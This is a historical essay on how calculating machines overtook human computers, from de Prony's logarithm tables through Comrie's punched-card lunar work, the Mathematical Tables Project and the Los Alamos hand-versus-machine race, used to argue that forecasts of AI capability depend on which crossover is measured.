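# How Machines Overtook Human Computers, and What This Implies for Forecasts of AI Capability

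## Human computers and the different ways a machine can overtake them

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Observatories, almanac offices, telephone companies and armies employed computers, some working alone and some in staffs of several hundred. Electronic machines later took over the work, and the word came to refer to them instead.

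Machines beat people at arithmetic many years before the computing staffs closed, so the takeover has no single date. In the summer of 1928, the astronomer Leslie Comrie of the British Nautical Almanac Office showed a colleague punched-card machines that added 20 or 30 figures a second, far faster than anyone could by hand, according to a recollection on Columbia University's computing history site. Yet hand computing was still the most common form of computing through at least the 1940s, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos used it until the mid-1950s.

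Even the end of the occupation is hard to date. Amy Shell-Gellasch, reviewing David Alan Grier's history of human computers for the Mathematical Association of America, writes that electronic computers replaced the large computing offices within two decades of the Second World War. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* puts the end of hand computation and computing teams in the 1980s, when the supply of electronic computers caught up with demand. Both can be right, since a large office may close while small groups carry on wherever machine time is scarce. The date when machines overtook human computers therefore varies by decades, depending on whether one measures the closing of the large offices or the end of hand computation. Anyone who forecasts when AI will overtake human experts also has to choose what to measure.

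### What a human computer did

A human computer followed fixed rules and, as Alan Turing wrote in 1950, had no authority to depart from them in any detail. Whoever wrote the rules, usually a mathematician, made the judgements. That person chose a numerical method for a formula or equation, decided how many digits to carry, and broke the calculation into single operations, one to a row.

Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives a very small case: the interpolation c = (a + b)/2, which estimates the value halfway between two neighbouring entries in a printed table. Every operation, however slight, had its own row and a blank space for the answer. With entries from a five-place table of sines, a completed sheet for the sine of 30.5° might look like this:

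| Row | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy a, the sine of 30°, from the table | 0.50000 |
| 2 | Copy b, the sine of 31°, from the table | 0.51504 |
| 3 | Add row 1 and row 2 | 1.01504 |
| 4 | Divide row 3 by 2 | 0.50752 |

The correct value is 0.50754. The missing 0.00002 comes from the rule, which treats the curve between two entries as a straight line, and not from a mistake by the computer. The mathematician had to decide beforehand whether the rule was accurate enough. Longer calculations chained many such blocks together, and complicated ones passed from one computer to the next.

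The best-known scheme for dividing this work among people came from Gaspard de Prony, who ran the French land-survey office, the Bureau du cadastre, in the 1790s. The new metric system divided the right angle decimally, which required new trigonometric tables. De Prony later said that he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour and decided to make logarithms the way a factory makes pins. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) describes how he organized the work. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas and the number of digits. A second group, who knew calculus, worked out starting values and wrote them on calculation sheets. The remaining workers completed the sheets by adding and subtracting, and the second group checked them.

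Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences. Take the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Subtracting each from the next gives the first differences 3, 5, 7, 9, and subtracting again gives 2, 2, 2. Since the second difference is constant, a person who doesn't know how to square a number can still extend the table: 9 + 2 = 11, and 25 + 11 = 36. For a polynomial of degree n, the nth difference is constant. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but polynomials approximate them closely over a short stretch. Rojas (2023) explains in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer* that workers with basic arithmetic could therefore build tables of many different functions. De Prony's scheme inspired Babbage to design machines for the task.

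In 1801 de Prony gave the size of his staff as 60 or 80 computers, but in 1832 he gave it as 150 to 200. Roegel, who went through the salary lists, thinks there were never more than 20 or 25. The workload fits his estimate, since 16 people could calculate 400,000 values twice each in 500 days at 100 values per person per day. Roegel also questions how far Smith's pin factory served as a model, because most of the computers did the same job, whereas each pin maker did a different one.

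The Mathematical Tables Project, a New York relief scheme that began in 1938 and grew to about 450 people, was organised more like a factory. Its sponsor was the US standards institute now called NIST. According to the institute's history, NIST's *Prehistory*, most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive ones in black pencil and negative ones in red. The rules posted on the wall were that black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and a sheet mixing the two colours goes to the next group.

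Checking took up a good part of the labour. The simplest method was to do each calculation twice. Two sections of de Prony's staff worked independently, and the British *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of astronomical tables for navigators, paid a "comparer" to check the computers' tables and correct mistakes. Duplicating the work exposes one computer's slips but not a faulty instruction that both computers follow, which is presumably why de Prony's mathematicians sometimes drew up different formulas for the same values.

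Taking differences gave a second way to check the work. If someone writes 17 for 16 in the table of squares, the second differences change from 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 3, 0, 3, and the position of the change shows which entry is wrong. A supervisor could find the error without redoing any of the original calculations.

### Who the computers were

Organized computing started in 1758, when Alexis Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute spent six months calculating how the pull of the planets would alter the return of Halley's comet. According to MacTutor, they predicted that it would pass closest to the sun on 15 April 1759, and it did so on 13 March. The 33-day error was at the edge of the one-month margin that History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley’s Comet* gives for the forecast. The *Nautical Almanac* then made computing regular paid work. It hired about 35 computers between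 1765 and 1811, and Mary Edwards was the only woman among them, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*.

By the twentieth century the proportions had reversed, and most computers were women. The Harvard College Observatory had begun hiring women after 1877 to work through a backlog of observations. AT&T hired women with mathematics degrees to help its telephone engineers, and the aeronautics laboratory at Langley, Virginia, set up its first women's computing pool in 1935. War raised demand again, and by the early 1940s the US Army was recruiting women mathematics graduates to calculate artillery tables.

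Accounts differ on how much education the work required. Shell-Gellasch's review describes most workers in the large offices as high school graduates who needed a job, while Smithsonian magazine presents computing as one of the few careers open to women with college degrees. The difference seems to come from how finely planners divided the work. A worker on the relief project in New York could spend all day adding, while at Langley one person took readings from an experiment's records, ran the calculation and plotted the graph.

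### The machines and what each left to people

Most human computers of the 1930s already used a desk calculator, a mechanical or electromechanical machine that did one arithmetic operation at a time. Los Alamos bought fast ten-digit models and slower, cheaper eight-digit ones. The operator had to read each instruction, key in the numbers and copy down the answer, so the calculator sped up the rows of a computing sheet without changing the sheet itself.

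Punched-card machines began as office equipment. Herman Hollerith developed them for the US census of 1890, and for decades they could do little more than count, add and sort. Archer dates the first IBM model that could multiply to 1931, and its standard version could not divide. Each machine read numbers from a stack of cards, performed one fixed operation on all of them, and punched or printed the result. People punched the original data, typed it a second time to verify it, wired the control boards and carried the cards from one machine to the next. This work was worthwhile when thousands of cards needed the same step, but much less so when a problem came up only once.

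The differential analyzer was an analogue machine in which the motion of linked, continuously turning mechanical parts traced the solution of a differential equation. Vannevar Bush built the most advanced ones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and only a few existed before the Second World War. An analyzer greatly shortened the work of calculating an artillery trajectory, which took 30 to 40 hours by hand. People had to reconnect the parts for each type of equation and tend the machine as it ran, and its accuracy depended on how well the parts fitted.

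Relay calculators again worked with digits, using switches called relays that an electric current opens and closes. People still wired the sequence of operations, but the machine could then go through it without anyone moving cards between the steps. IBM delivered two of these calculators to the Army's ballistics laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, in December 1944. They could divide, and Archer ranks them as the fastest multipliers before the ENIAC, the Army's electronic computer.

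Electronic computers replaced moving switches with vacuum tubes, which made arithmetic so fast that setting up the calculation became the slow part. The ENIAC's first operators had to set switches and connect cables for each new calculation. The stored-program computer removed that step by holding its instructions in memory. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes the Cambridge machine EDSAC as the first truly practical one, and the US National Bureau of Standards completed another, the SEAC, in 1950. Someone still had to choose the numerical method, write out every operation in order and judge whether the answer made sense, as mathematicians had done in de Prony's office.

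### Five crossovers

A capability crossover is the date at which a machine first does better than people by a stated measure. For human computers five measures are worth keeping apart:

- The speed crossover comes when the machine does the bare calculation faster than a person or a staff.
- The whole-job crossover comes when the machine is faster from request to checked result, counting set-up, checking and breakdowns. Set-up time is the time it takes to prepare the machine for a new problem before it produces any result.
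- The cost crossover comes when a checked result costs less by machine than by hand.
- The workload crossover comes when machines do most of an organization's computing.
- The staffing crossover comes when the organization disbands its hand-computing staff, or the job ceases to exist.

A hypothetical office shows how much the thresholds for overtaking human computers can differ. It employs 20 human computers in two teams of ten. A standard job takes one team five working days and costs $400 in wages. The team spends four days on the arithmetic, which it does in duplicate, and one day laying out sheets and comparing results. Working 250 days a year, the two teams can finish 100 jobs.

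In 1946 the office rents an electronic machine that does the arithmetic for one job in two hours, but preparing it for a new problem takes 15 days, and checks and repairs take two more. By 1949 the operators have a stock of tested set-ups, which cuts preparation to two days and checks and repairs to one. The machine and its crew cost $200 a day. In 1952 a better machine costs $300 a day and finishes a whole job in one day.

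| Year | Machine time, request to checked result | Cost by machine | Jobs by machine | Jobs by hand | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 17¼ days | $3,450 | 2 | 98 | Speed |
| 1949 | 3¼ days | $650 | 20 | 100 | Whole-job |
| 1952 | 1 day | $300 | 60 | 100 | Cost |
| 1955 | 1 day | $300 | 150 | 90 | Workload |
| 1961 | ½ day | $150 | 400 | 0 | Staffing |

The first and last dates are fifteen years apart. For the first six years, the human computers are as busy as ever even though the machine calculates faster, because the engineers respond to quicker answers by asking for more of them. A visitor who timed the arithmetic in 1946 might have told the staff to look for other work at once, while someone who looked only at the payroll in 1952 would conclude that the machine had changed nothing.

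Machines could overtake human computers in a different order from the one in the table. A slow machine that runs overnight with one attendant could become cheaper than a staff before it becomes faster. Wages change as well as machine prices. Computing a year's *Nautical Almanac* paid £70 in 1767 and £225 during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. An office can also stop using machines it has adopted, as the Nautical Almanac Office did when it gave up its punched-card work after Comrie left in 1936.

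Staffing is the easiest of the five to observe and probably the least reliable guide to what machines can do. Mary Edwards and the other *Nautical Almanac* computers lost their work for more than four years after 1793 because they were ten years ahead of the calendar. The New York relief project shrank in 1943 when its parent agency withdrew, before the ENIAC had run a problem. Job titles also mislead. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California replaced the title "computer" with "engineer" around 1970, when members of its computing group were already writing programs.

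Every crossover except the last two also depends on the human baseline, the measured or assumed human performance to which the machine is compared. Estimates of this baseline can vary widely, as they do for de Prony's office. Louis Saget, asking for a raise in 1795, claimed to compute 200 logarithms a day and to be among the best on the staff. A contemporary report of 600 results a day from 15 computers averages 40 each, or 80 if every value was calculated twice but counted once. A machine that produced 100 a day would have been faster than the average human computer but slower than Saget's claimed rate.

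The baseline also shifts when people get better tools. A navigator using the reference books of the early 1760s needed more than four hours to find a ship's longitude from the position of the moon. The *Nautical Almanac* cut this to 30 minutes, Colonial Williamsburg reports. A machine that took an hour would have been faster than that navigator before the almanac appeared, but slower than the same navigator afterwards.

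## Making mathematical tables, from punched cards to the end of printed tables

The *Nautical Almanac* saved navigators time because human computers ashore had done most of the arithmetic years ahead. The moon's position was very hard to compute. Its path depends on the sun and planets as well as the earth, and the astronomer Ernest Brown had expressed it as the sum of many terms, each rising and falling with its own period. Brown's printed tables listed the values of every term. To find the moon's position, a computer looked up each term, followed complicated instructions and added the results. Sadler (2008) recalls in *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* that a reasonably experienced person needed about six hours to do this for a single date. A long run of dates took less time per date, but the almanac needed two positions for every day of the year.

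### Comrie's lunar cards

When Leslie Comrie joined the Nautical Almanac Office in the mid-1920s, "retired Cornish clergymen with long white beards" calculated the almanac, according to Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie*. They worked from logarithm tables. Comrie wanted to use ordinary business machines instead. He saw that punched cards suited calculating the moon's position because the terms in Brown's lunar theory repeat, so a card punched with one value of a term could be reused in each cycle.

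Suppose one term cycles through the values 2, 5, 8 and another through 1, 4, 7, 3, with each value on its own card. The totals for successive dates are 3, 9, 15, 5, 6, 12 and so on. No pair of cards repeats until the thirteenth date, so seven cards give twelve totals. The moon's real periods do not fit together evenly, so no group of cards ever recurred.

The Office kept a pack of cards for each of Brown's tables. For each half-day, an operator took the next card from every pack by hand, and a tabulator added the group and printed the total. The operator cut the pack when Brown's instructions called for a jump to another column of the table. A sorter then returned the used cards to their packs.

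Comrie reported that the staff punched 20 million holes in half a million cards, and that the machines added about 100 million figures in seven months to cover the years 1935 to 2000. This is consistent with the speeds he gave, since at 25 figures a second, the middle of his range, the additions would take about 1,100 hours, or seven months of 37-hour weeks.

Comrie put the cost at less than £1,500 by machine and £6,000 by hand, and thought the second figure was, if anything, too low. £6,000 would have paid Sadler's starting wage of £6 a week for 19 years. The sorter and tabulator cost about £2 a day to hire, or some £430 for seven months even if the Office paid for every calendar day, so cards, punching and wages may well have cost more than the machines. Both totals come from Comrie, who campaigned for mechanical computing, and the £6,000 is an estimate for work that nobody did by hand.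 But even if he overstated the machines' advantage by a factor of two, they would still have been much cheaper.

Comrie had been less confident in April 1928, when he described a punched-card method for filling in the gaps between calculated entries of a table. The method was far faster than a desk calculator, but he concluded that the equipment was too expensive to be practical in most cases. The difference is probably that the lunar work reused its cards. Comrie thought it wasteful to punch a number for a single use, and in the lunar work a card might serve 20 times.

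Comrie gave conflicting dates for the lunar work. In *The application of commercial calculating machines to scientific computing* (1946), he dated it to 1928 and remembered Brown watching that summer. But in a 1932 paper he wrote that the Office used the machines in 1929, and that punching started six months before the sorter and tabulator arrived. The 1932 account is more specific and was written closer to the events. It also fits History of Information's *Key Achievements of Leslie J. Comrie*, where the project starts in 1928 and continues into 1929. Most likely, punching began in 1928 and the main run followed in 1929. Brown may have seen a trial on borrowed machines, or Comrie may have misremembered the year.

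The low cost also depended on low wages. Sadler describes one operator feeding the tabulator and sorter while another mixed the next groups of cards by hand, fast enough to keep up. Worn cards jammed and tore, and someone had to remake them, sometimes from scraps picked out of the machine. The Office paid one penny per 100 figures for some routine work. When Comrie offered a bonus to the operators of a Burroughs adding machine, their hourly output nearly doubled.

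In August 1936 The Post's *Handling Figures* told New Zealand readers that Comrie's machines had brought "absolute accuracy" and abolished much monotonous mental effort. The junior staff may still have found their work monotonous, since a packet of computing sheets for one year ran to about 61 pages, and a worker usually filled in a single line across all of them before asking what to do next.

The accuracy of the results was also harder to check than the newspaper suggested. Different people had calculated different parts of the lunar sum at different times, so Comrie asked Andrew Crommelin, a retired astronomer known for work on Halley's comet, to calculate the moon's position independently at 100-day intervals. Very few of Crommelin's results agreed with the Office's. Sadler, who had to reconcile them, found misread instructions, faulty interpolations and arithmetical slips, and decided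 that even the agreements were accidental. After much work, the two men concluded that the Office's values did represent Brown's tables, so Crommelin's solo calculations had been a poor check on the machine work.

### Did the work stop in 1936?

Archer writes that the Office discontinued Comrie's method when he left in 1936. Sadler, who joined in October 1930 and succeeded Comrie as head, gives a different account. The Office had apparently lost its hired machines before Sadler arrived, because the rental period ended before the lunar work was finished. For the rest of Comrie's time, staff took their cards to other people's machines, usually for half a day when the government's Stationery Office had one free. They also hired a multiplying punch to help calculate the positions of the sun and planets for 1940 to 1960, a project Sadler calls the largest scientific use of punched cards up to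 then.

The work continued after Comrie left. During the war, staff ran the old lunar cards through a tabulator in an Admiralty accounts department and copied them to a newer format on Sundays. They finished the calculations up to the year 2000 on the manufacturer's machines at Cirencester. Papers Past's *Mechanical Calculation*, a newspaper report of a talk Comrie gave after leaving the Office, treats the job as done, but Sadler remembers that the final stages were still unfinished in 1935.

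Sadler wrote from memory decades later and is vague about years, but he was there, whereas Archer mentions the matter only in passing in a history of Los Alamos. The Office may have paused its use of punched cards for a few years after 1936, but the claim that it abandoned them is wrong.

The Office lacked regular access to the machines. It got its first full installation only in 1952–53, more than twenty years after Comrie had shown that cards could cut the cost of a large job to a quarter. Even then, Sadler thought the equipment only "probably paid its way", after counting breakdowns, retraining and the effort of changing methods. He came to believe the Office would have gained by waiting longer.

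In the meantime a cheaper machine did much of the work. From 1933 the Office used National accounting machines, made for bookkeeping, which could hold several numbers at once and transfer them between registers. An operator could use one to build up a table from its sixth differences, or to check a finished table for errors by taking its differences. Babbage had designed his engine to do roughly the same thing a century earlier. The machines broke down often. In one case a machine gave a run of wrong answers that none of the mechanics could explain, until Sadler noticed that an operator was resting her hand lightly on the keyboard.

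### Eckert at Columbia and the Naval Observatory

Comrie believed that Brown's enthusiasm on returning to America first interested Wallace Eckert, an astronomer at Columbia University, in punched cards. In 1933 Eckert asked Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, for one of the company's new multiplying punches. Archer reports that IBM donated a modified one early in 1934, and Eckert's laboratory used its machines to compute planetary orbits and process observations for star catalogues.

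The two men disagreed about equipment. Comrie wanted unmodified commercial machines so that other people could use his methods. Eckert kept asking IBM for changes and designed a control switch that took several machines through a series of calculations with little handling of cards. Columbia University attributes the difference partly to money, since Comrie had no backer like Watson to supply him.

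In 1937 the laboratory became the Thomas J. Watson Astronomical Computing Bureau, which was open to all astronomers. Eckert published a manual of punched-card methods in 1940, and the bureau became a model for wartime installations at Aberdeen and Los Alamos.

That year Eckert moved to the US Naval Observatory in Washington to run its almanac office, where he set up punched-card machines to calculate navigation tables for ships and aircraft. Somebody still had to set the figures in type, and could get any of them wrong. In the wartime British office two people read each set of proofs, and at one time every member of staff had to read 20 pages a week. Proofreading had diminishing returns. Sadler remembered Comrie going through another author's table and finding about 300 errors on the first reading, 20 more on the second and five on the third.

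Eckert dealt with this stage by having IBM build a typewriter that took its figures directly from punched cards. It arrived in February 1945, in time to produce the 1946 *Air Almanac*, according to Columbia University. On one sample page, a person typed only the names of the planets.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

In 1938, while Eckert's bureau was calculating orbits by machine, the Mathematical Tables Project began making tables with pencil and paper a few miles away in Manhattan. It belonged to the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal agency that created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, explains that the project's main aim was to keep people busy with useful work, rather than to produce tables quickly.

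The project's finances also favoured hand work. The WPA paid the computers, while the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) supported the mathematicians and provided money for premises and equipment, so the people planning the tables got labour nearly free but had to pay for machines. NIST reports that they obtained a few used adding machines, most of which needed refurbishing, and kept them for calculating starting values and verifying results. A punched-card installation that did the work of 400 people would have defeated the project's purpose of providing jobs. The size of the payroll is therefore very weak evidence about whether hand computing was still the cheapest way to make a table.

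The Christian Science Monitor puts the staff in 1940 at more than 300 rather than 450, and reports that half of them used only paper and pencil. Accounts also differ on who these computers were. An interview in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) describes them as homeless people, while Communications of the ACM's *Be Careful What You Wish For* calls them out-of-work clerks and bookkeepers.

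Many of the mathematicians had also struggled to find work. Gertrude Blanch, who led them, had a doctorate from Cornell University but no prospect of a job in mathematics. She heard about the project in a night class taught by Arnold Lowan, its director. No successful mathematician would risk being associated with a relief scheme, according to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*. Washington Technology reports that the planners included women, Jews, black people and disabled people with advanced degrees whom other employers would not hire as mathematicians.

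Blanch's planning group had about a dozen mathematicians for 450 computers. Since most of the computers could only add, the mathematicians needed methods that used as little multiplication and division as possible. Their 1941 table of natural logarithms, which covers every whole number up to 99,999 to sixteen decimal places, shows how they managed it. They took the logarithms of the primes up to 10,009 from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had calculated in the eighteenth century. Composite numbers then needed only addition, because ln(AB) = ln A + ln B. That left about 8,400 larger primes, for which Roegel gives the formula:

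ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/[3(2n² − 1)³] + …

If n is an odd prime, its two neighbours are even, so their logarithms can be found from those of smaller numbers. For n = 7, half the sum of ln 6 and ln 8 is 1.935601, and adding 1/97, or 0.010309, gives 1.945910, which is correct to six places. For primes above 10,009, the next term in the series is too small to affect the twentieth place. Each prime therefore needed only one difficult division, which the planners could give to the few people able to do it. The rest of the work was adding and halving.

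The project controlled errors by testing the same figures in several ways. The computers worked to 20 places, and the project tested the differences before and after rounding to 16. Two other volumes gave the logarithms of the same numbers divided by 10,000, so the sum of any ten entries in one set had to differ from the sum of the matching ten in the other by exactly 40 ln 10. The project also multiplied the base-10 logarithms in a British table by ln 10, compared them with most of its own entries above 10,000, and found no errors in either table.

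These checks turned up 13 wrong values in Wolfram's table, most or all of them printing mistakes. Comrie, by contrast, once found several thousand errors in one author's published set of tables of higher functions. A large staff of barely trained people could produce extremely accurate tables if the planning and checking were good enough.

NIST counts 37 volumes, including tables of exponentials, trigonometric functions and Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves and heat in round objects. Scientists were slow to respect the work because relief labour carried a stigma. The project's reputation improved only after Cornelius Lanczos, who had worked with Einstein, joined the planners.

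After the WPA withdrew in 1943, the project moved elsewhere in New York. Lowan kept it going with paid war work, including tables for radio navigation, plans for bombing minefields, and calculations for the atomic bomb, though the staff did not know what those calculations were for. The Navy paid for the project after the war. In 1948, according to Roegel, some of the staff moved to Washington to become the Computation Laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards.

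By then some of them had changed their methods. IBM's *Proceedings, Scientific Computation Forum, 1948* (1950) lists Blanch at the Bureau's new institute in Los Angeles and her former colleague Ida Rhodes at its machine development laboratory in Washington. At the forum, Blanch gave a talk on taking differences with an IBM accounting machine. Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described finding errors in a table with a calculating punch, which took about 1,500 differences an hour.

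### Why people stopped needing tables

A printed table stores answers so that its users do not have to calculate them. Suppose that calculating a value takes ten minutes and looking it up takes one. Each use saves nine minutes, so a table that took 20,000 hours to make must be used about 133,000 times before it saves more time than it took to make. If a machine makes the same table in 200 hours, about 1,300 uses are enough, and tables of functions that few people need become worth printing. Once users have computers that can calculate the value in less than a minute, looking it up takes longer than calculating it, so the table no longer saves time, however quickly it can be made.

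A computer can easily calculate a sine without a table. For the sine of 30.5°, a program can use x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, where x is the angle in radians. Here x is 0.532325, and the sum is 0.532325 − 0.025141 + 0.000356 = 0.507540. This is correct to five places and slightly more accurate than the 0.50752 that a human computer would get by interpolation. The multiplications are tedious by hand, but even an early stored-program computer could do them in a fraction of a second.

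A machine also replaced Brown's tables of the moon, which he had arranged to spare human computers as much calculation as possible. Around 1950 IBM was displaying a large calculator, the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, in a shop window in New York, and one of its demonstrations was to calculate the moon's position. Eckert had programmed it to start from Brown's theory and do the trigonometry directly instead of using the tables. An astronomer who compared the results with Brown's tables found one error, which was in the tables. In 1951 Eckert, Sadler and several American colleagues planned to use the same machine to calculate new lunar positions for 1952 to 1959, and Sadler estimated that this saved his office about £50,000.

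At first, computers increased the supply of tables. More were published in the 1950s than in any earlier decade, according to *Communications of the ACM*. But by the end of that decade, most big universities and research institutions had a computer, and their staff could calculate common functions whenever they needed them. The journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, founded in 1943, was renamed *Mathematics of Computation*, a change that *Communications of the ACM* dates to 1959. Over the next two decades, the publication of new tables nearly stopped.

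One of the last great successes of table making, the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions with Formulas, Graphs, and Mathematical Tables*, came out during this decline. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, both veterans of the New York project, edited it, and the National Bureau of Standards published it in 1964, six years after Abramowitz's death. Roegel considers it the project's greatest legacy. Its formulas remained useful to anyone writing a program to calculate the functions.

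### What table makers expected

Table makers in the 1950s were keen to have computers. According to a later historian's summary in Communications of the ACM, it was unclear at first whether the new machines would increase the demand for tables or end it, and an ageing generation of table makers hoped for an increase. The summary names nobody who held this view, but what table makers wrote and worked on at the time gives some further evidence.

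In 1946, when the ENIAC was new, Comrie was mainly concerned with which machines to use. He complained that physicists and engineers rushed to build special equipment before checking whether they could buy something suitable. He accepted that a special design was easier to justify where human computers cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year, plus supervision and office space. His points about the cost of calculating were sensible, but he did not address whether people would still want the tables.

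Other projects went ahead as if demand for tables would continue. In the late 1920s Comrie had set out to calculate lunar positions as far ahead as 2000. The Office finished the work, but a better method began to replace the results in the 1950s. A new edition of his interpolation manual came out in 1956, and an enlarged index of mathematical tables, with Comrie among its authors, appeared in 1962. This doesn't prove that the people involved had considered whether tables would last and expected them to. They may simply have been serving the readers they had.

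Someone who predicted in 1940 that machines would be better than the New York staff at making tables by the early 1950s would have been about right. But that prediction covered only how tables would be made, and the larger change was that people stopped wanting tables. A table maker who relied on it would have bought a computer, and the record output of the 1950s would have seemed to confirm the choice. To foresee the loss of demand, a forecaster had to ask what scientists and engineers used tables for, and whether the same machines would let them get their answers without tables.

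The change came later for people without a computer. The Nautical Almanac Office launched a star almanac for land surveyors in 1951, and Sadler recalls that its sales grew every year and the publisher repeatedly had to reprint it. Schools and undergraduates used four-figure tables until electronic calculators replaced them in the 1970s. Printers were still producing the tables in 1978, and Communications of the ACM reports that a two-foot stack of brand-new copies printed that year was on sale in a thrift shop in 1990.

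## Hand computers and punched-card machines at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was short of people, unlike the Mathematical Tables Project. It had plenty of money, but every recruit from outside needed housing and a security check. Its physicists also needed an unusual amount of arithmetic. They had too little uranium and plutonium to settle questions by experiment, and many of their equations had no exact solution, so they had to calculate answers numerically. From 1944, some of the staff did these calculations with desk calculators and others with punched-card machines, at first on two floors of the same wooden building.

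### The hand-computing group

Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, two physicists who had run a hand-computing group at Berkeley, started another soon after they reached Los Alamos in March 1943. Lewis counts about a dozen volunteers that spring, many of them married to scientists. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, encouraged scientists' families to work because they needed no extra housing or clearance. The laboratory ran a nursery school, and two of the computers, Jean Bacher and Mici Teller, alternated mornings and afternoons to share childcare. By the end of the summer the group had about 20 members, mostly because the Women's Army Corps had sent recruits. It later grew to 25, the largest group in the Theoretical Division.

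Mary Frankel, who was married to Stanley and had degrees in psychology and mathematics, wrote the instructions. She split each problem into parts that several people could calculate at once and told them how many digits to carry. Five or six computers worked a four-hour shift, and most problems took from part of a day to a few days. The computers did the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked the results at intermediate points.

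Donald Flanders, a mathematician from New York University, took charge in late summer. He gave nearly everyone the same calculator, the fast ten-digit Marchant, and designed new forms to speed up the work. But the calculators often broke down, partly because dust blew in from the unpaved road, and sending them away for repair took weeks. The physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis began repairing them in their own office. They stopped when the administration objected, but the critics begged them to start again as the number of working calculators fell, according to Harlow and Metropolis (1983), in *Computing & Computers*.

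### Mitchell's forecast

By the autumn of 1943 the group could not keep up. Its hardest problem was calculating how neutrons spread through awkwardly shaped pieces of uranium or plutonium, which the physicists needed to know to work out how much material a bomb required. Hiring more people would have required more housing. In October Frankel and Nelson took the problem to Hans Bethe, the head of the division, who raised it with the laboratory's governing board. Dana Mitchell, a board member in charge of buying equipment, had done the same job for the physics department at Columbia University and knew of Eckert's punched-card bureau there. Mitchell suggested that Los Alamos buy IBM machines too.

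Mitchell estimated that a single calculation would take the hand computers six to eight months and that the machines might do it in three to four weeks. These figures come from *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a chapter of Anne Fitzpatrick's 1999 dissertation on the laboratory's early hydrogen bomb work. They imply that the machines would be roughly six to twelve times as fast as the hand computers.

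Mitchell's claim is hard to check because there is no record of anyone doing the calculation both ways. The time for hand work is an estimate, like Comrie's £6,000 for the lunar tables. The laboratory also changed its plans before the machines arrived, deciding in February 1944 to use them for implosion, a bomb design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. By that summer the physicists had found mathematical methods that let the hand group quickly calculate the neutron problem, the job Mitchell had wanted machines to do. The machines probably did some of this work as well, since Archer lists neutron calculations among their wartime jobs.

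### How the card calculations worked

The core of the installation, eight machines including three multiplying punches, arrived on 4 April 1944, about six months after Frankel and Nelson had asked for help. In an implosion calculation, each card held the numbers for one point in space, and a deck of cards described the whole implosion at one instant. Operators put the deck through about a dozen machine operations to move the calculation forward by one small step in time, then began the next cycle. Each card spent one to five seconds at each machine, according to Harlow and Metropolis.

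Punched cards were clumsy for small jobs. Interpolating halfway between two table entries takes four rows on a hand computer's sheet. In Archer's reconstruction, the same interpolation on punched cards takes eleven operations on three machines, with a multiplication by 0.5 in place of the division by 2. This would not be worthwhile for a single value, but Los Alamos needed 1,000 cards for each material, giving its pressure under different conditions. The hand group calculated a small number of these values, and the machines interpolated the rest.

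Naomi Livesay, a mathematician with six months' training on IBM machines, worked out the wiring with Frankel and Nelson. They prepared the first implosion program in February and March, so the machines could start on it within about a week of delivery. Set-up took much longer than a week in total, but most of it happened before the machines arrived.

### The tests of March and April 1944

The program was ready in March, but there were no machines to run it on, so Frankel, Nelson and Feynman tested it with the hand group. Each computer had a Marchant calculator and did only one operation. One added, another multiplied, another cubed, and each passed her result to the next on an index card. This was closer to Adam Smith's pin factory than de Prony's office had been.

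The physicists set up the line to find mistakes in the program, but it also matched the speed they had predicted for the IBM machines. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that it was "a hell of a lot faster" than having each person do every step.

Mitchell's estimate of six to eight months presumably assumed that people would work in the old way. If so, part of the gain that Mitchell expected from machines could have come from reorganizing the staff. The size of that part cannot be determined, because the forecast and the test concerned different calculations.

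The machines came partly disassembled, and IBM could not send anyone to a secret site. Feynman, Frankel and Nelson put them together from wiring diagrams before the Army's technician arrived two or three days later. In April Feynman had the hand-computing group race against the machines.

Accounts of this race differ. Metropolis, who was there, described it in his article with Harlow and in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection. Lewis, Archer and Fitzpatrick reconstructed it later. *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives a popular version.

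| Account | At first | Later | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow and Metropolis | Hand group ahead | Repetition wore the group down | To certify that the machines were properly assembled and working |
| Voices of the Manhattan Project | Hand group ahead | Group tired "as the day wore on" and the machines passed it | To check reliability |
| Fitzpatrick | Level for two days | Machines ahead on the third day, and the group gave up | To check the procedure |
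| Lewis | Nearly level for two days | Machines ahead once the group tired | To test the assembled machines |
| Archer | Level for a couple of days | Group tired | To check the machines' results |
| National Museum of Nuclear Science & History | Hand group ahead on the first day | Machines won because they did not tire | To see whether the machines were worth using |

The museum is probably wrong about the purpose of the contest. By April the laboratory had bought the machines and decided what to use them for, so it had little reason to test whether to adopt them. It did need to know whether the machines, which three physicists had assembled from diagrams, gave the right answers, and repeating the calculation by hand could show this. Feynman seems to have made it a race to keep people interested in a dull job. Harlow and Metropolis write that his cheering spurred the group on, and that the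 work had served its purpose by the time the group tired.

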